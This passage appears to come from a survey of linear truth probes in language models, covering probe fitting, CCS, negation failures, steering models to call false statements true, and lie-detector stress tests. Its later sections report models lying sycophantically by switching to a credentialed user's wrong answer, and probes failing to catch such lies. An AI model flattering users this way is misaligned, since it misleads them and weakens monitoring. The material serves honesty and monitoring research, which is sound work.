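Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, choose a layer by the probe's scores instead. They take the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95 percent of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's AUROC. If the best layer scores 0.96, for example, they take the first to reach 0.937. They prefer an early layer because their probes on later layers carried over less predictably to new conditions.

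### Two clusters that change with model size

Before fitting any direction, Marks and Tegmark plotted each set of activations with PCA. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements from the simple sets formed separate clusters in the first two components. The clusters appeared in the early-middle layers for simple statements and in later layers for more complicated ones. In charts accompanying the paper, statements joined by "and" separated about four layers after plain city statements in the original Llama-13B.

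The clusters are visible because truth is one of the main ways the statements in these sets differ. Statements about companies, taken from Azaria and Mitchell, instead formed three clusters, one for each sentence template. But when Marks and Tegmark plotted other sets along the components they had found for cities, true statements again separated from false ones. A PCA plot can therefore miss structure, as with mixed lists of places.

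The number comparisons show the effect of model size most clearly:

- In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty".
- With 13 billion parameters, true and false statements separate, but "larger than" and "smaller than" do so in opposite directions.
- With 70 billion parameters, both kinds separate along the same direction.

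In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are opposite. A feature for whether the first number is larger would explain this, because it would be present when a "larger than" statement is true and when a "smaller than" statement is false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, including something like truth in general. The evidence for this trend comes from three sizes of one model family. The directions for city statements and their negations also do not align in some layers.

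### Logistic regression and the difference of means

The standard way to fit a linear classifier is logistic regression. It turns an activation x into a probability that the statement is true,

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and chooses w and b to minimize

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]

where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The direction is w.

Marks and Tegmark compared this with a simpler method, which they call mass-mean probing. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts that of the false ones, μ⁻:

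θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To classify new statements of the same kind, they correct this direction with the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their own group's average. The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹θ, which makes the method the same as linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. They prove that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression also finds Σ⁻¹θ, though possibly with a different length.

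An example in two dimensions shows how far apart the two directions can be. Suppose true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and the covariance within each group is

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The difference of means is (2, 0). The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]/0.19, so the corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees from the difference of means.

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but it is strongly correlated with the variation in the first coordinate that is unrelated to truth. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of that variation. The averages remain 2 apart, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.44. If the groups are normally distributed, accuracy rises from 84 to 99 percent.

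### Which direction to use for steering

As with "cat" and "happy", the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one to add. Adding the difference of means to the average false statement, at (−1, 0), gives exactly the average true statement. If one instead moves along the classifier's direction until the classifier gives the same reading as for the average true statement, the step is (1.10, −0.99) and ends at (0.10, −0.99). The first coordinate has moved only about half as far as it should, and the second, which is unrelated to truth, has changed by about one standard deviation.

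Whether this matters depends on how the later layers compute whether a statement is true. If we knew the linear formula they used, we could raise its output most efficiently by moving the activations along its weights. In a blog post, EleutherAI considers the case where we do not know the formula. Any linear formula that predicts the labels better than a constant guess must have a higher average output for true statements than for false ones. Adding the difference of means therefore raises the output of every such formula. Adding any other direction would lower the output of at least one of them, so the difference of means is the safest choice in the worst case.

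A real model may be far from this worst case. In the two-dimensional example, a formula with weights (1, 2) classifies 63 percent of statements correctly, and a step along the classifier's direction (1, −0.9) lowers its output. Every formula whose output falls with this step classifies less than 69 percent of statements correctly. If the later layers distinguish true statements from false ones accurately, a step along either direction would change their output in the right way, and only the size of the effect would differ.

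*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives another argument for the difference of means. Adding the average difference to all the negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This follows almost directly from the definition of an average, and it does not show that a smaller distance produces better behavior.

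The experiments are more informative. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviors, such as refusing requests and accepting correction, and the difference of means worked better than a classifier's direction on all seven. For accepting correction, the model gave the intended answer 90 percent of the time with the difference of means and 82 percent with the classifier. Part of the gap may come from the length of the vectors. Im and Li set the classifier's vector to one standard deviation and multiplied it by at most 3, and their illustration shows that such a vector can be much too short.

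In real activations, the two directions are sometimes nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more.

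A classifier's direction also depends more on the particular examples than the difference of means does. The set of negated Spanish statements has 354 entries, while an activation in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so many different directions can separate the examples perfectly. With fewer examples than numbers, the matrix Σ has no inverse, and one has to add a penalty or use a substitute for the inverse. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies whether a model will solve a problem, refitted its directions five times, leaving out different questions each time. The two least similar versions of a classifier's direction typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

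The covariance correction can also make a probe worse when conditions change, because Σ describes only the examples used for fitting. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes to easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A score of 0 meant a probe did no better than one fitted to Bob's wrong answers, and 1 meant it matched a probe fitted to correct answers without Bob. On average, the difference of means scored 0.69, logistic regression 0.68, and the corrected difference 0.60.

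### Finding a direction without labels

All these methods need someone to label the statements, which is a problem for questions that people cannot answer or often get wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

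For each yes-or-no question, they made two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word, so the team subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then fitted a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p, minimizing the average of

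[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 meets this condition, so the second term lowers the loss when one of the two probabilities is small. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

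The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong both have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and kept the better one, so their method uses the labels a little. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even some random directions score well when the sign is chosen this way, so they compared their probes with random ones.

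Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including movie reviews, news topics and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for five models. (They left a sixth out of the average because it had been trained on most of the questions.)

| Method | Uses labels to fit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted for bias toward one answer | No | 67.2 |
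| First principal component of the differences between paired activations | No | 70.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7 |

PCA does almost as well as CCS, which suggests that the special loss matters less than pairing the texts and subtracting the averages. The direction also worked on other tasks. When the team fitted it only to Amazon reviews, average accuracy was 71.8 percent, slightly higher than when they fitted it to each task separately.

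The team also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Only UnifiedQA did much worse. Its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations may therefore have held the right answer when the output did not. But Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt and not from the model copying the errors.

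Many properties other than truth are opposite for the two texts in a pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after removing the one between "Yes" and "No" may not be the model's knowledge. Mallen and colleagues found CCS weaker than methods that use labels. In their test with hard questions and Bob, CCS scored 0.54, while logistic regression on the same kind of paired texts scored 0.75.

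### Moving between subjects

Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to one set of statements and tested them on other sets. The difference-of-means direction classified statements about as well as logistic regression, on both old and new subjects. Probes fitted only to separate likely from unlikely text did not accurately classify statements as true or false, so likelihood alone does not explain the results.

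A direction ranks statements, but classifying them also requires a cutoff between true and false, and a cutoff chosen on one dataset may not work on another. Azaria and Mitchell had this problem when they tested their probe on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, another Meta model. At layer 28, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64 percent, because it classified too many sentences as true. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.88, a value chosen using some of the new sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71 percent. Marks and Tegmark also found that their training sets often did not determine the best cutoff, and they concentrated on the direction.

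### Making the model call false statements true

To test whether the directions affect the output, Marks and Tegmark added them to activations while the model judged whether Spanish translations were correct. A typical prompt ended with "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'. This statement is:". They added the directions at the statement's last word and at the token marking its end, in the group of layers they had identified by patching (layers 7 to 13 in Llama-13B). They had fitted the directions to other statements, mostly about cities, so the experiment also tested them on a new subject.

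They measured the effect by the difference D between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. For false statements, the normalized effect is

(D after the change − D for false statements)/(D for true statements − D for false statements)

The score is 0 if the change does nothing and 1 if the model becomes as confident in false statements as it normally is in true ones. For true statements, the researchers subtracted the direction, and a score of 1 means the model's confidence in them fell to its normal level for false statements. The table shows results from an earlier version of the paper.

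| Statements used for fitting | Method | Llama-13B, false to true | Llama-13B, true to false | Llama-2-13B, false to true | Llama-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
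| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Using the most effective direction changed Llama-13B's answer to true statements from TRUE with 77 percent probability to FALSE with 92 percent probability. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the answer.

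This is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth in particular. Marks and Tegmark say that directions fitted to likely and unlikely text had much smaller effects. That is correct for logistic regression. But in turning false statements into true ones, the difference of means for likely text had 85 to 88 percent of the effect of the difference of means for cities, and a larger effect than logistic regression fitted to cities. The gap between the two differences of means was wider in turning true statements into false ones, especially in Llama-13B.

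The comparison between methods is also uneven because their vectors differ in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same output from its own probe as the average true statement's activation. The difference-of-means vector is then the whole difference between the two averages, while the logistic regression vector is only the part of that difference along the classifier's direction, which is shorter the larger the angle between the difference and that direction. In the two-dimensional example, the vectors have lengths of 2 and 1.49, respectively.

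A second experiment removes this problem by choosing the best strength for each vector. Marks and Tegmark changed only layer 10 of Llama-13B. For false statements, D was normally −0.45. The best strength raised it to 0.43 with the difference of means and to 0.39 with logistic regression, both fitted to cities and their negations. For true statements, D was normally 0.55, and the difference of means lowered it to −0.79, while logistic regression lowered it only to −0.18. The difference of means is still clearly better at making the model reject true statements, but it loses most of its advantage in making the model accept false ones.

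## Testing the direction on other kinds of statement

A direction that separates true statements about cities from false ones may track truth or something that accompanies it in short, plain sentences. Adding "not" is a simple test, because it reverses a statement's truth while barely changing its wording.

### Early probes fail on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with the 33-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA, which has 60 layers. They also tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives accuracy in percent.

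| Test statements | Statements used for fitting | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Plain, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | Plain, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | Plain, all topics, and negated company statements | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Plain, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated company statements | Plain, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
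| Negated company statements | Plain, all topics, and negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would be right about half the time, and most of the probes fitted to plain statements did worse than that. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated fact the same score as its plain version and be right about 18 percent of the time. The actual accuracy of 37 to 41 percent suggests that the probes responded to "not", but too weakly. Adding negated statements on another topic to the fitting set helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other feature that matches truth in the fitting sets, such as being true and containing no negation.

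CCS, the method that needs no labels, failed in a different way. When fitted to pairs of a statement and its negation, it reached a loss as low as 0.003, but its accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 percent. In the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect "not", which gives as low a loss as detecting truth would. Subtracting the separate averages for plain and negated statements should have prevented this, but a nonlinear probe like the one used here can still pick up other differences between the two groups.

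### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They collected statements on six topics, added negated versions, and recorded the activations at the full stop in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then approximated each activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one.

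| Statement | τ | p | τp | Shift from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is 1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So t_P marks whether the claim would be true without the "not", while t_G marks whether the whole statement is true.

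To estimate both vectors, let d_A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and d_N the same difference for negated statements. The formula gives d_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and d_N = 2(t_G − t_P), so t_G = (d_A + d_N)/4 and t_P = (d_A − d_N)/4. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, these estimates are the least-squares solution that Bürger and colleagues use.

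Now suppose someone fits a difference-of-means probe to affirmative statements only. Its direction is that of t_G + t_P. The gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is then proportional to

(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative, and true negated statements score lower than false ones. For example, if t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the probe is (1, 2). "Paris is not in Japan" shifts the activation by (1, −2) and scores −3, while "Paris is not in France" shifts it by (−1, 2) and scores 3. If the activations vary little around these points, the probe ranks every true negated statement below every false one, and its AUROC is 0. If the two vectors have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. Bürger and colleagues saw something close to this in layer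 12, where true and false negated statements overlapped along the direction fitted to affirmative ones.

They tested the account on topics left out of the fitting. Classifying by t_G worked well for both affirmative and negated statements. Classifying by t_P worked well for affirmative statements but got nearly every negated one wrong.

### Whether two directions are enough

To look for further directions, the team averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each set, then ran PCA on these averages. With affirmative sets alone, one component explained about 60 percent of the variance. With negated sets included, the first two components together explained slightly more than 60 percent, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding sets of statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no clear third component.

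Almost 40 percent of the variance remains. Some of it is specific to a topic, because a new direction could still separate true from false city statements after the team removed t_G and t_P from the activations. Marks and Tegmark's true and false number comparisons separated along t_G but not t_P, as if the model treated the comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated.

Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier from t_G, with corrections for polarity and statement length. The table gives its accuracy in percent, as reported in an early version of the paper. All three methods learned from both affirmative and negated statements.

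| Test | Classifier based on t_G | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression does just as well, so most of the benefit there comes from including negated statements in the fitting set. The role-play result is more striking, but it rests on only 49 lies and 55 truthful replies, which one of the researchers hand-picked as clear cases. In a typical scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. Nearly all the lies came from scenarios with such an incentive, so a classifier could have detected the incentive instead of the lie. The team checked this using honest replies given despite an incentive and measured 90 percent accuracy, but they had only six such replies.

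Bürger later took part in a larger test, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight published probes, and many failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came with the same character description, which prevents a probe from doing well by recognizing the prompt.

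### How the two directions change with depth

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes fitted to plain city statements separated new true statements of that kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated city statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They began to rank negated statements correctly only in the middle layers.

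The lengths of t_G and t_P explain this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's share was shrinking. Since these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, the formula predicts reversed scores at layer 7, no separation at layer 12 and correct scores in later layers.

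This suggests that the early layers represent whether the city and country match, and that the model combines this with "not" only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

Depth doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where t_G should dominate, and their probes still did badly. Their model was older, their probes were nonlinear, and they read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could be the cause.

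### Statements that require counting or arithmetic

All the statements so far can be judged by recalling one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that take several steps to judge. One set requires counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Another contains equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and its wrong answers are off by at most 10.

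A probe fitted to such statements had an AUROC near 1 when the list had two cities and about 0.8 when it had three. Going up to five cities made little further difference. The model can judge many two-city statements by checking each city separately, as it would for two facts joined by "and", so the AUROC seems to drop once the model has to count. A probe fitted to two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one fitted to five-city lists reached 0.82.

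The truth of equations became readable only in later layers. Probes fitted to equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on those with three. A probe fitted to equations with two operations still scored below 0.65 on those with three.

At layer 25, the truth direction explained 17 percent of the variance for plain city statements and about 1 percent for five-city lists. It also explained only 1 percent for equations with one operation, yet those separated well, so a small share of the variance does not by itself explain the poor separation in the harder sets.

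A simpler explanation is that the model has not worked out the answer by the full stop. It has 8 billion parameters and cannot write down intermediate results. If it cannot finish the calculation, the activation contains no truth value for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so they could not tell this explanation apart from a poor choice of direction. The five-city lists are the exception, because a probe fitted to the right examples found information there that the two-city probe missed. Harder statements in these sets are also longer, and length itself could affect the probes.

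### Asking the model to judge

People usually fit truth probes to bare statements but may want to use them while a model is answering questions. Poulis and colleagues therefore put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the last token.

The new directions for plain, negated and joined city statements were almost perpendicular to the directions for bare statements. Different wordings of the request, including one that asked for "TRUE or FALSE", gave directions similar to one another. Some probes fitted to bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the request was present.

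The request also helped some probes generalize. Without it, a probe fitted to equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple kinds of city statement, and a probe fitted to equations with two operations did poorly on them. With the request, the scores rose to 1.0 and 0.96. This improvement appeared in the Llama models. In the Gemma models, the main gain was for probes fitted to counting statements and tested on simple city statements. No wording of the request made the probes work on the harder counting tasks.

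Adding unrelated text of the same length changed the directions less and did not produce the same gain. When the team kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. This may be because the model is about to answer when it reaches "Answer:", so its activations there contain the same kind of information even for very different statements. A probe fitted there may detect the upcoming answer more than a judgment the model makes while processing the statement.

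### One truth direction or many

The strongest case against a single truth direction comes from comparing different tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and math. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer the questions and marked each answer right or wrong. For each set, they then fitted a probe to the activations at the end of the answers.

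Probes trained on similar sets, such as two collections of trivia questions, worked on each other's questions, but most other combinations did much worse. Cosine similarities between the probes were mostly below 0.5 and had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred. When probes could use only a few of the activation's 3,584 numbers, they mostly used different ones, with less than 15 percent overlap for most pairs of tasks.

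Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 in magnitude, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 is far above chance. When many of the numbers in an activation are correlated and a probe is restricted to a few, the selection can be almost arbitrary, so even two probes for the same property might show little overlap. The probes also predict whether the model's own answer is right. They could do this by detecting questions that are too obscure or too hard, and difficulty may be represented quite differently in biology and in arithmetic.

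The tests on left-out tasks are more convincing. A probe fitted to six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to the seventh itself. Even the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes did not match the seventh task's own probe.

Fitting one probe to all seven tasks worked almost as well as fitting a separate one to each. This might seem to prove that the tasks share a direction, but it does not. Suppose truth shifts the activation along a different vector uᵢ of length 1 in each task, and that these vectors are all perpendicular. The sum w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₇ then satisfies

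w · (τuᵢ) = τ

for every one of the seven tasks. The combined probe separates right from wrong answers in all of them, although they have nothing in common. On an eighth task with its own perpendicular direction, it would be no better than guessing. Only a task left out of the fitting can distinguish a shared direction from such a sum.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports a more hopeful result from this kind of test, with probes fitted to more than 40 datasets. More varied fitting data improved performance on both new and familiar tasks, and variety mattered more than the number of examples, so six tasks may be too few.

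Newer measurements still find low similarity between directions for different kinds of question. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models. No cosine similarity exceeded 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that cosine similarity is the wrong measure. They fitted probes to five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

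| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

A probe fitted to any one of these types worked well on the other four. For example, the probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the ordinary cosine similarity between the probes for these two types was close to zero.

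The explanation is that two probes can have very different weights on the many dimensions along which activations barely vary, without any effect on their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the scores. For example, suppose the activations' two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in largely opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998.

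Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure predicted how well a probe transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The high figure is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is a correlation between two probes' scores, and one of those probes was fitted to the test domain and separates it almost perfectly. Any probe whose scores correlate with that probe's will also do well there. The measure also cannot predict transfer without labeled examples from the new domain, because it requires a probe fitted to them. It is mainly useful for showing that low cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two tasks share a truth direction, and it does not explain away the failures on left-out tasks.

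### Flattery and reversed expectations

Probes fitted to the five types of truth did not transfer to two kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and math questions, then asked them again after a user with impressive credentials had stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and the model switched 8.5 percent of the time. The comparison cases used the same questions, but the user agreed with the model's original answer. The probes separated the lies from these cases with an AUROC of about 0.55.

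In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracked truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would have an AUROC near 1. The result was again about 0.55, so the probes tracked neither reliably.

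A probe fitted to all the domains together worked well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that single-domain probes had missed. But a sum of separate directions would give the same result, and they mention this possibility.

The gap between sycophancy and other lies comes partly from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes fitted to the other types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar drop only when the team used a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

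### Directions of every degree of generality

To show that broad and narrow truth directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first five directions found this way all worked well across domains. After removing these and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they fitted a separate probe to each domain. These probes were accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in the others.

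In a related experiment, they erased all linear information about one type of truth and refitted the probes. Each probe still worked in its own domain but no longer transferred to some of the others, and which ones depended on the type of truth erased. Both experiments fit their hypothesis that some directions work for nearly all domains, some for a few and some for only one. But the narrow directions may not represent truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and any pattern in how it phrased false statements of one type would also produce a direction that works only for that type.

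The team then steered Llama-3.1-8B with these directions on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions for single domains raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring but not for steering.

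The effects are very small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent or lowering them by about 7 percent. The test also favors directions fitted to facts. The general direction was fitted partly to sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction did even worse. Marks and Tegmark produced much larger changes by adding truth directions while a model labeled statements TRUE or FALSE, a task closer to what their directions had been fitted for.

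### Changing the wording and the source

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes get worse when a statement's presentation changes superficially but its meaning stays the same. This happened across several probing methods, model families and datasets, and the problem was no smaller on datasets where the model usually answers correctly. The paper concludes that models judge truth partly by how closely a statement resembles their training data. The results also fit the narrower conclusion that the model still represents truth but the probe's direction picks up changes in style.

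Most comparisons change wording, subject and difficulty at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied them separately. They took 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude rewrite them as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. They fitted probes to the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC on new questions in the textbook style was 0.775.

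| Change | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing styles | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from another dataset, MMLU | 0.12 |
| Medical questions from another dataset, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes lost about a third of their advantage over guessing when tested on a new style of statement, and about three-quarters on MedMCQA. To find out why, the team rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA and kept the answers the same. The AUROC was 0.561 before rewriting and 0.559 after, so the format was not the cause. The team suspects the way people wrote the wrong answers, but only because it ruled out other causes. The probes also tended to reject correct statements containing a negation, a weakness Levinstein and Herrmann had found three years earlier.

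### Tests for a new truth probe

A new truth probe should pass most of these tests before anyone relies on it outside the data used to fit it:

- Negated statements, scored separately and at several layers. An average over plain and negated statements can hide an AUROC of 0 on the negated ones.
- A kind of statement or task that was completely absent from the fitting set. New topics within the same sentence template are too easy.
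- Counting and arithmetic, together with a check that the model itself can answer the questions.
- The same facts in other styles, and comparable questions from a dataset that other people compiled.
- Additional sentences that have no bearing on the statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that such sentences often change the scores of truth probes. A request to judge the statement and a long conversation before it also belong in this test.
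- Lies and truthful answers given under the same prompt, including sycophantic answers and characters with false beliefs.
- A cutoff chosen in advance. For one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.
- A comparison with simply asking the model. In the two larger models of the same study, the probability of "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct ranked answers about as well as the probe did.

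## Working out what a truth direction tracks

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may not track truth. True statements also tend to use likely wording, to agree with what the text treats as accepted, and to match what the model would answer if asked. Any of these properties could produce a high AUROC, so the useful tests use true statements that lack some of them or false statements that have some of them. The table shows how a statement should score on the direction under each explanation.

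| Statement | Truth | The model's own answer | What the text treats as accepted | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | Low | Low | Low | High |
| A false answer that the user has told the model to give | Low | High | Unclear | Unclear |
| A false opinion of an expert in the text, which the model rejects when asked | Low | Low | High | Unclear |

Tests with negated statements already count against likely wording as the whole explanation. The other explanations are harder to separate.

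A direction can't track truth on matters the model has no information about. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its activations must encode that outcome. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. The paper's probe beat the best prompt-based predictor by 7.4 percentage points at telling refusals from made-up answers, but by about 3 points or less at telling right answers from wrong ones. At most, then, a truth direction can track the model's own judgment of what is true, which is close to what people mean by a belief.

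### What would make an activation a belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Some researchers deny that models can have beliefs, because all they do is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make any. Similarly, a model might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. It also might not, since forming beliefs is not useful in every situation.

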